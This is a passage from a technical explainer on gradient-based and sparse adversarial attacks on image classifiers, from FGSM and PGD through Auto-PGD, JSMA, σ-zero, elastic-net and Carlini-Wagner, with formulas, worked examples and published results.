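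| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 limit applies to preprocessed pixel values, so it isn't on the usual 0-to-1 scale. As ε increased for one image, the logits changed nearly linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in small, isolated pockets.

More recent support comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. If the linear approximation is good, a model should be robust when ‖h‖₁ is small. On ImageNet they found an average ‖h‖₁ of 3,013 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 57 for one trained to resist attacks. They then trained a transformer on clean images only, with a penalty on ‖h‖₁. It had 51.6% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, compared with 56.1% for a model trained on adversarial examples. The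 penalty worked well only in networks with smooth activation functions, and barely helped in a network built from piecewise linear units.

FGSM treats the loss as linear, but the gradient at the original image is evidently a poor guide to the loss 32 grey levels away. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues measured an FGSM error rate of 63% to 69% for every ε between 2/255 and 32/255, compared with about 20% without an attack. If the loss were linear, a larger ε would always do more damage, yet this sixteenfold increase made almost no difference.

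| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | White-box | L∞, fixed budget | Untargeted or targeted | One image and its label, or a target class | One forward and one backward pass |

### Taking several smaller steps

The remedy is to recompute the gradient along the way. Suppose that the attacker may change two features by up to 0.5 each, and that the label changes when the following score falls below 0:

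$$s(\delta)=1-\delta_1-0.2\,\delta_2+3\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

At the start, increasing either feature lowers the score, so FGSM moves to (0.5, 0.5). The score there is 1.15, higher than the starting score of 1, because the last term outweighs the others. If the attacker takes steps of 0.1 instead, the first step leads to (0.1, 0.1), where the slope for the second feature has already changed sign. From then on, the attack raises δ₁ and lowers δ₂, reaching (0.5, −0.3) after five steps. The sixth step would take δ₁ to 0.6, so the attacker cuts it back to its limit of 0.5. The score at (0.5, −0.4) is −0.02, so the attack succeeds.

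Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this procedure for images as the *basic iterative method*. It starts from the original image and repeats

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathrm{loss}(F(x_k),y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and the clipping returns every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. They used steps of one grey level, with 10 steps at ε = 8/255 and 20 at ε = 16/255.

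An untargeted attack on ImageNet tends to produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. To produce more interesting ones, the targeted version aims at the class that the network considers least likely. It was also the stronger attack, even when any wrong label counted as a success. On an undefended Inception v3 network at ε = 8/255, the network still classified 26.4% of images correctly under the untargeted version, but only 1.8% under the targeted version. Since every targeted success is also an untargeted one, the untargeted search must have missed adversarial examples within its limit.

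Training a classifier on one-step adversarial examples can make it much more accurate under one-step attacks but barely help against iterative ones. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 this way, its accuracy under a one-step attack at ε = 8/255 rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, but its accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack rose only from 1.8% to 3.0%.

| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
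|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | White-box | L∞, fixed budget | Untargeted or targeted | One image and its label, or a target class | One forward and one backward pass per step; 10 to 20 steps in the original experiments |

### Projected gradient descent

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues recognised that the basic iterative method is a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard technique for constrained optimisation, and added random starting points.

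1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Take a step of size α along the sign of the gradient.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region, which under L∞ means clipping each pixel.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from other random points. The attack succeeds on an image if any run does.

The name causes some confusion because an untargeted attack climbs the training loss. As *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) remarks, people say "descent" although the sign is that of ascent. (It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

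Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the permitted region around each of several test images. The runs reached many local maxima of the loss, which were far apart but had similar loss values, with no outliers, so the loss PGD reached depended little on where it started. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would also withstand the others. They trained networks on PGD examples and attacked them with increasing effort. The table gives the networks' accuracy under these attacks.

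| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | not given | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | not given | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | not given |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | not given |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | not given |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | not given |

FGSM cut the accuracy of an MNIST network trained only on clean digits to 6.4%, so adversarial training clearly helped. But the strongest attack on the adversarially trained MNIST network still caused more than twice as many errors as FGSM did.

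Step size also matters, because a pixel that starts at one end of its range must move 2ε to reach the other. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) therefore used 40 steps of 2ε/40 with a random start and 40 steps of ε/40 without one. Mądry and colleagues' 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST add up to 0.4, less than the 0.6 between the two ends, which may partly explain why 100 steps did better. PGD can even be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too small. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, PGD was weaker at a step size of 0.01 and overtook FGSM only at about 0.05. A typical current setup, from *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), is 20 steps of ε/4 with three random starts.

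Under an L∞ limit, keeping only the sign of the gradient can make an attack stronger than using the raw gradient. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared the two on a robust CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. After seven steps, sign-based PGD had pushed 86.9% of pixel changes to the limit and reduced accuracy to 43.2%. With the raw gradient, only 59.1% reached the limit, and accuracy was 44.5%. Pixels with small gradient entries hardly moved, although moving them further would not have increased the L∞ norm. Clipping was part of the problem, because it erases information about size at each step. When Yang and colleagues let a hidden, unclipped copy of the perturbation accumulate the raw gradients, accuracy fell to 42.9%, slightly lower than with the sign.

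| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | White-box | L∞ or L2, fixed budget | Untargeted or targeted | One image and its label, or a target class | One forward and one backward pass per step, times the number of starts; typically 20 to 100 steps |

### The step and the projection under L2

Under an L2 limit, as in the linear example, the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to the chosen length:

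$$\text{L}_\infty\text{: } \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(h)\qquad\qquad \text{L}_2\text{: } \alpha\,\frac{h}{\|h\|_2}$$

The projection also depends on the norm. Under L∞, the attacker clips each entry of δ separately. Under L2, the attacker scales any perturbation longer than ε to δ · ε/‖δ‖₂, which keeps its direction. For δ = (0.3, 0.4) and ε = 0.25, clipping gives (0.25, 0.25) and scaling gives (0.15, 0.2). In both cases the attacker also clips the image to the valid pixel range. This cannot make the perturbation larger, because the original image was already in that range.

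### Auto-PGD

The conjecture that PGD is about as good as a gradient attack can be has held up well for Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later reduced the network's accuracy to 44.0% with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. For many other networks, tests with PGD had greatly overestimated robustness. Croce and Hein attribute this to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and their Auto-PGD changes both.

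The attacker sets only the number of iterations. The step size starts at 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and the algorithm reviews it at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations these come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
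- The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the best loss found has not improved since.

After halving, the search restarts from the best point found so far, since small steps are only worth taking near a good candidate. Early on, the large steps explore the permitted region, and the later ones refine the result. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous move. (Momentum of this kind also appears in attacks designed to transfer between models.)

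The second change concerns the scale of the logits. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 alters no label, but it turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the first section into 2,000, 1,000 and 0. The correct class's confidence score is then 1 to within rounding error, and the other two are so small that a computer stores them as 0. The cross-entropy gradient, which depends on these scores, also becomes 0, so the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with the *difference of logits ratio*:

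$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

Here Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, so the loss is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Dividing by Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ keeps the loss the same when all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after multiplying the logits by 1,000. The formula needs at least three classes. A targeted version uses the target class's logit in place of the largest other logit and adjusts the denominator.

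Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 35 with the new loss, but the average gains were small. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best single version of PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. With the new loss, it was 50.5% under PGD and 48.5% under Auto-PGD. On average, changing the loss lowered robust accuracy more than the automatic step size did.

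The choice of loss made a large difference for some models. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 79.7% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031, but only 41.2% against the targeted version of the new loss, run against nine wrong classes in turn. Most entries of the cross-entropy gradient for this model were exactly zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

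Even an automatic attack's performance depends on its implementation. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how closely it approaches the best result that any attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
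|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | White-box | L∞ or L2, fixed budget | Untargeted or targeted | One image and its label, or a target class | One forward and one backward pass per iteration; usually 100 iterations per run |

### What a result at one ε establishes

A successful attack at ε = 8/255 shows that the smallest successful perturbation is no larger than 8/255, but not whether 2/255 would have been enough. The size of the perturbation doesn't settle this, because sign steps push most pixels to the limit even when smaller changes would succeed.

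An attack may fail only because it stopped too early. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image models with PGD at a fixed L2 limit of 0.25, first with 10 steps and then with 200. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct classifications after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, while the same figure for DINO ViT-S/16 fell by only two percentage points. Across all 42 models, the 10-step results were essentially useless for predicting how much more a model would lose with 200 steps. The longer attacks took 41 hours of GPU time instead of 2, which explains why people are tempted to stop early.

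A robust accuracy figure also applies to only one norm and one value of ε. Among the CIFAR-10 models surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the highest robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255 is 75.3%, up from 45.8% in 2017. That figure does not determine the same model's accuracy at 12/255. The gap between two models can also change with ε. The two defended transformers that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested were 0.4 percentage points apart at 1/255 and 4.5 points apart at 4/255.

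No classifier can do better than guessing when ε is 0.5 or more, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues use this argument to dismiss the 70% accuracy that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported at ε = 0.7 after testing with FGSM alone.

To estimate the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, an attacker can repeat a fixed-budget attack with different limits (ε), each time halving the interval between a limit that fails and one that succeeds. Each image then needs its own ε, which some of the libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested do not allow.

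## How do attacks change as few input values as possible?

Gradient-sign attacks change nearly every pixel by a small amount. A sparse attack may change a pixel completely, for example from black to white, but tries to change as few pixels as possible. This suits inputs such as malware files, where most changes would break the file. Some sparse attacks minimise L0 directly. Others use L1, which is easier to minimise and tends to favour few changes. (The extreme case, the one-pixel attack, needs only confidence scores and belongs with the black-box attacks.)

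### Why the L0 norm gives no useful gradient

If an attacker has changed a pixel by 0.3, changing it by 0.29 or 0.31 instead leaves L0 the same, so the derivative is 0. L0 drops by 1 only when the change reaches exactly 0, where it has no derivative. The attacker therefore can't use gradient descent on L0 to find which pixels to restore.

That leaves a search over sets of pixels, and there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 32 pixels out of 784. With a linear classifier, the attacker can skip the search. They multiply the size of each weight by the distance its feature can still move in the helpful direction, then change the features with the largest products until the label flips. In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so the ranking shifts with every change. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that minimizing L0 is NP-hard, which means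 that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Practical attacks either choose pixels greedily or replace L0 with a smoother function.

### JSMA

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) presents a greedy attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It starts from the *Jacobian*, a table of the derivatives of each output with respect to each input value. For an MNIST classifier, the table has 784 × 10 entries, each giving the rate at which one class's output rises as one pixel gets brighter. JSMA uses the derivatives of the logits because softmax makes the derivatives of the confidence scores too extreme to be informative.

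The *saliency map* turns the Jacobian into a score for each pair of pixels. For a target class t and pixels p and q, let

$$\alpha_{pq}=\sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\frac{\partial Z_t(x)}{\partial x_i},\qquad \beta_{pq}=\sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\ \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial Z_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here α is the effect of brightening both pixels on the target's logit, and β is the effect on the sum of all the other logits. A pair qualifies only if α > 0 and β < 0, meaning that brightening it raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of the others. Of these pairs, the attack picks the one with the largest −αβ.

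JSMA uses pairs because very few single pixels meet both conditions. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 but a sum of 0.1 for the other classes, so it fails the second condition. Another has −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which satisfies both conditions and gives a score of 26.55. Pixels in larger groups could offset each other's failures more often, but there are many more such groups to check.

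The attack then runs as a loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Find the best qualifying pair among the pixels still available.
3. Raise both pixels to their maximum value of 1 and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network predicts t, if the number of changed pixels has reached a set limit, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise return to step 1.

JSMA never undoes a choice, so a pixel that looked useful early stays changed even if later changes make it unnecessary. The saliency map also treats all the other classes alike. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA rejects it because β is positive, even though the least likely class may have no chance of being predicted.

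Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, a small convolutional network, by trying to make it misclassify each of 30,000 MNIST digits as each of the nine wrong classes. Each attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 112 in practice, and 97.10% of the 270,000 attacks succeeded. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. The hardest digits to imitate were 1 and 7.

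A second version, which darkens pixels instead of brightening them, succeeded only 64.7% of the time. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels leaves the network with less information for classifying the image. The attack also has fewer pixels to change, since most pixels in an MNIST image are already black.

JSMA changes few pixels, but the change can still be visible because it turns each one fully white. Papernot and colleagues showed digits to 349 people recruited online. Participants correctly named 95% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those with more. People could therefore still read most of the digits. The experiment doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that people cannot perceive the perturbation, because participants were asked only whether each image was a digit and which one.

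JSMA's main limitation is the cost of searching through pairs. A 784-pixel image has 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 of them. Changing 32 pixels takes 16 steps and about 4.7 million pair scores, which a computer can handle easily, and each attack in the original experiments took less than a second. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes in 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, 342 times as many as an MNIST classifier, so it has about 117,000 times as many pairs. They put the work at 2³⁶ operations, or roughly 69 billion, for every step. Scoring single values would be much cheaper, but they found that JSMA's success rate then fell dramatically, so they recorded it as failing on ImageNet. (Their own L0 attack, which starts with every pixel and discards the unimportant ones, did work there.)

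| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | White-box | L0 | Targeted | One image and a target class | One Jacobian and a search over all remaining pairs per step; about 307,000 pairs at first on MNIST, and 2³⁶ operations per step on ImageNet |

### σ-zero: a smooth stand-in for L0

An attacker can avoid the search over pairs by replacing L0 with a function that has a gradient. The σ-zero attack uses

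$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma},\qquad \sigma=0.001$$

Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a large change. The perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.1, 0) from the first section has an L0 norm of 2, and this formula gives 0.989 + 0.909 = 1.898. A change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. Each term is steepest at a change of about 0.018 and nearly flat at 0.3. Minimising the sum therefore keeps the perturbation sparse by pulling small changes back to 0 while hardly affecting large ones.

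σ-zero minimises the sum of this stand-in, divided by the number of input values d, and a loss on the logits:

$$\max\Big(Z_y-\max_{k\neq y}Z_k,\ 0\Big)+\mathbb{1}[C(x+\delta)=y]+\frac1d\,\hat\ell_0(\delta)$$

The first term is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The second adds 1 while the label is correct. Both become zero once the network misclassifies the image, which leaves only the sparsity term to minimise. If removing changes makes the label correct again, the first term becomes positive and moves the image back across the boundary. σ-zero therefore needs no search for a constant c, unlike the L-BFGS attack.

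Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest entry, so that the largest becomes 1 or −1.
2. Take a step against it and clip the image to the valid range. The first step has size 1, enough to move a pixel from one end of its range to the other.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to exactly 0.
4. Raise τ slightly if the network misclassifies the image, and lower it if not. Reduce the step size.

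The threshold starts at 0.3, so the first iteration keeps only values whose gradient is at least 30% of the largest. When Cinà and colleagues tested the components separately, they found that the smooth stand-in led the attack to change every input value slightly, and that the threshold made the perturbation sparse.

The σ-zero paper compares its attack with others at 1,000 iterations each. The Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original, came closest to σ-zero in perturbation size. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) is quicker but less precise. The table gives the median number of changed values, counting each colour channel of a pixel separately.

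| Model | σ-zero | Brendel and Bethge | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 11 | 16 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L1 robustness | 32 | 34 | 52 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 23 | 31 | 58 |

On the ordinary ResNet-18, changing five of roughly 150,000 input values was enough to cause misclassification for half of the images. σ-zero took 1.2 seconds per image on this model, compared with 232 seconds for the Brendel and Bethge attack and 0.7 seconds for FMN. σ-zero's counts of changed values are not comparable with JSMA's 32 pixels, because σ-zero accepts any wrong class, while JSMA has to reach a chosen one.

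Cinà and colleagues also tested attacks with a fixed limit on the number of changed values. One of these, Sparse-RS, is a random search that uses no gradients. On one MNIST model with a limit of 24 pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on 98.9% of images and σ-zero on 98.1%, so knowing the gradient isn't always an advantage under L0. It clearly helped on the ordinary ResNet-18, where σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images with a limit of 100 values and Sparse-RS on 89.3%.

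| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | White-box | L0, minimum-norm | Untargeted | One image and its label | One forward and one backward pass per iteration; 1,000 iterations in the main tests |

### The elastic-net attack

L1 is the other common substitute for L0. It is convex, and in the linear example minimising it put the whole change into a single feature. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, built the elastic-net attack on this idea. It minimises

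$$c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

where f is a loss on the logits that reaches its minimum once the network predicts the target class. The attack takes f from Carlini and Wagner, and with β = 0 the whole formula reduces to their L2 attack.

The L1 term produces exact zeros because it pulls small changes towards 0 as strongly as large ones. The squared L2 term's pull is proportional to the change, so it weakens as the change approaches 0. L1 has no derivative at 0, so the attack handles it in a separate step. After each gradient step on the other two terms, the attack resets every input value that has changed by at most β to its original and moves every other value back towards its original by β. With β = 0.1, the changes (0.3, 0.05, −0.12) become (0.2, 0, −0.02). The experiments mostly used β = 0.001.

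Several iterations may produce a successful adversarial example, and the attacker has to choose one. They can keep the one with the smallest combined distance, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², or the one with the smallest L1 distance. Chen and colleagues compared both rules with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on randomly chosen target classes. All three succeeded every time, with these average distances:

| Attack | L1, MNIST | L1, CIFAR-10 | L1, ImageNet | L2, ImageNet | L∞, ImageNet |
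|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 22.5 | 13.6 | 232 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Elastic-net, combined rule | 17.4 | 8.2 | 69 | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| Elastic-net, L1 rule | 14.1 | 6.1 | 41 | 1.60 | 0.29 |

On ImageNet, the elastic-net attack with the L1 rule needed less than a fifth of the total change, but its largest single change was about ten times as big.

A small L1 norm doesn't guarantee a small L0 norm, since many tiny changes can have a small total. When Cinà and colleagues ran the elastic-net attack on the ordinary ResNet-18, it changed a median of 460 values, compared with 5 for σ-zero. On the CIFAR-10 model trained for L1 robustness, the medians were 800 and 32. The elastic-net attack is therefore a poor way to find the fewest values an attacker has to change.

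| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net | White-box | L1 mixed with L2, minimum-norm | Targeted or untargeted | One image and a target class, or its label | A full optimisation for each value of c; 9 values with 1,000 iterations each in the original experiments |

### L1 Auto-PGD

Projected gradient descent also has an L1 version, but for years it was weaker than other L1 attacks. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, traced this to the limits on pixel values. A typical L1 limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 12. Without limits on pixel values, the best step would change only the value with the largest gradient, by all 12 units. But no value can change by more than 1, so the best valid step goes through the values from largest gradient to smallest and moves each as far as it can go, until the changes total 12. In an image with random brightness,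 a value can move by half its range on average, so the step changes about 2ε values, or 24 for ε = 12.

The projection had a similar flaw. Earlier attacks first shrank the perturbation to fit the L1 limit, then clipped the pixels to the valid range. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and an attack step would raise two pixels by 0.6 and 0.4, but the first can rise by only 0.1 before reaching maximum brightness. Shrinking gives (0.35, 0.15), and clipping then gives (0.1, 0.15), which uses only half of the limit. The exact projection applies both constraints together and gives (0.1, 0.4), which uses the full limit. Croce and Hein showed that it takes essentially no longer to compute and that it improved almost every L1 attack they tried.

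Their L1 Auto-PGD uses the exact projection and adjusts itself in three ways:

- **Number of values moved.** The first steps move a fifth of all values at once, about 614 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, because moving 24 at a time would be too slow. At regular checkpoints the attack resets this number to two thirds of the number of values changed in the best perturbation so far.
- **Step size.** It starts at ε and shrinks when the perturbation has stopped getting sparser. If the perturbation is still getting sparser, the attack returns to the full step size and restarts from the best point.
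- **Limit.** A stronger variant spends 30% of its iterations with a limit of 3ε, 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε. The best perturbations within ε tend to lie on corners and edges of the permitted region, which are hard to reach directly but easier to approach from outside.

Croce and Hein combined this attack with two others into an L1 version of AutoAttack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined a different set of minimum-norm attacks. Their combination matched or beat AutoAttack under L1 on 8 of 13 defended models with 4,000 queries per image, and on all 13 with 12,000. They also point out that available benchmarks of defended models do not cover sparse perturbations, so a high ranking on one is little evidence of resistance to the attacks in this section.

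| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Auto-PGD | White-box | L1, fixed budget | Untargeted or targeted | One image and its label, or a target class | One forward and one backward pass per iteration; 100 iterations in the main comparison |

### Do L1 attacks need large changes to a few values?

An L1 limit of 4 allows an attacker to change four values completely or 400 values by 0.01 each. L1 attacks tend to concentrate their changes in a few values, which might suggest that they depend on large changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this by also capping the change to any single value. They ran L1 Auto-PGD and two other L1 attacks on six ordinary classifiers, for 18 combinations, and looked for the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of each attack's uncapped success.

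In all 18 cases, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success, and in two cases a cap of 2/255 did. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, partly because the researchers chose caps that met the 95% threshold. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%, while the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, L1 Auto-PGD succeeded on 89% of images without a cap and on 85% with a cap of 4/255. Using the full L1 budget of 20 under that cap requires changing at least 1,275 values, compared with at least 20 without it.

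The attack has to stay within the cap while it runs. Shirian and colleagues also tried running L1 Auto-PGD without a cap on a CIFAR-10 network and trimming the finished perturbation to 16/255. This succeeded on 47% of images, compared with 92% when the cap applied throughout and the attack could redistribute the change. For FMN, the corresponding rates were 4% and 92%.

A cap sometimes increased the success rate. On an ImageNet transformer, a cap of 32/255 raised the success rate of L1 Auto-PGD from 63.5% to 78.75% of images. The uncapped attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples within its L1 limit, as the untargeted basic iterative method did on ImageNet.

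The results were more mixed for adversarially trained models. An attack on a network trained for L1 robustness could still be capped at 32/255. But on two transformers trained for L∞ robustness, L1 Auto-PGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. A likely reason is that a cap forces the attacker to spread the change over more pixels, and models trained for L∞ robustness are best at resisting small changes to every pixel.

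## How does the Carlini and Wagner attack cover three norms?

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner published three targeted white-box attacks, one each for L2, L0 and L∞. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels, and the L∞ attack keeps the L2 attack's loss but penalises large changes differently. Carlini and Wagner built the attacks to test *defensive distillation*, a training method that had stopped almost every earlier attack. All three succeeded against it on every image.

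### The L2 attack

Like the L-BFGS attack, the L2 attack minimises a weighted sum of distance and loss, but its loss compares logits:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Here t is the target class and κ is a margin that the attacker chooses, usually 0. The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the third class, f is 2. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest other logit, and the attack can then improve its objective only by shortening the perturbation. With κ = 10, f keeps falling until the target leads by 10. This takes a longer perturbation, but the network then misclassifies the result with high confidence.

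The linear example from the first section, where the boundary is 0.2 from the input, shows why it helps that f stops falling. The score starts at 1 and drops by 5 per unit of distance d, so the attack minimises d² + c · max(1 − 5d, 0). With c = 0.04, the minimum is at d = 0.1, halfway to the boundary. For every c from 0.08 upwards, the minimum is exactly on the boundary, whereas with the cross-entropy loss of the L-BFGS attack, this happened for only one value of c.

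The choice of c still matters on a neural network, because a large c makes the first steps follow the direction in which f falls fastest, regardless of distance. On MNIST, values of c below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best distance found with any c for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98% of images.

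To keep every pixel valid, the attack optimises a new variable w instead of δ:

$$x_i+\delta_i=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big)$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a pixel value between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = 3 gives 0.998. A pixel that is exactly black or white would need an infinite w, so the implementation stretches the range very slightly. The attacker can now use optimisers that don't support limits on the variables. Carlini and Wagner tried three optimisers, which found equally good solutions, and chose Adam, a variant of gradient descent, because it converged fastest.

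Gradient descent can still get stuck in a poor local minimum, so the attack also starts from several random points around the original image, no further from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

The attack's last step is to round each pixel value to a whole number, because image files store only whole levels from 0 to 255. Rounding mostly didn't matter for earlier attacks, but these perturbations are so small that it can undo their effect. When that happens, the attack changes one pixel at a time until the image fools the classifier again, which never failed in the experiments.

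### The test of seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit difference after testing seven versions of f. They tested each version with three ways of keeping pixels valid: the change of variables, clipping inside the objective (so that the network always receives a valid image), and clipping after each step. The table gives average L2 distances on MNIST for random targets, and the success rate where it was below 100%.

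| Objective | Change of variables | Clipping inside the objective | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| Difference in confidence scores | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| The same, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Target's score, up to 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of the target's score | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
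| Difference in logits | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| The same, smoothed | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

The averages cover successful attacks only, so a short distance beside a success rate of 44% mostly means that the attack failed on the hard cases. (The distances are also about twice those in Carlini and Wagner's main MNIST results. They do not explain the difference, so the table is mainly useful for comparing the methods with each other.)

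How pixels were kept within their limits mattered less than the choice of objective. With the logit difference, clipping after each step worked slightly better than the change of variables. Clipping inside the objective worked worst, because a pixel pushed far past its limit has no gradient to bring it back. Carlini and Wagner still adopted the change of variables. Clipping after each step can disturb an optimiser that carries momentum between steps, such as Adam.

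Cross-entropy always succeeded, but under the change of variables its perturbations were a quarter larger than those of the logit difference. Carlini and Wagner argue that this is because no single c suits cross-entropy. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly from an image to its adversarial example, so the target's confidence score stays near 0 at first and then climbs steeply. They measured a gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and ½ at the closest adversarial example. To move at all, the attack needs a c larger than the inverse of the first gradient, or about a million. Near the boundary, a c that large outweighs the distance term, so the attack takes the quickest route to the target class rather than the shortest.

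This fits the objective that raises the target's score to 0.5, for which the average c was about a million. It also fits cross-entropy measured against the *correct* class. But cross-entropy measured against the target is steep from the start, because a logarithm changes quickly near 0. The objective based on the logarithm of the target's score has the same property, and it did nearly as well as the logits. (The printed formula, −log(2Fₜ − 2), has no real value for a confidence score, so Carlini and Wagner presumably meant −log(2Fₜ).) The test is therefore good evidence for the logit difference but weaker evidence against cross-entropy in general.

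### The L0 attack

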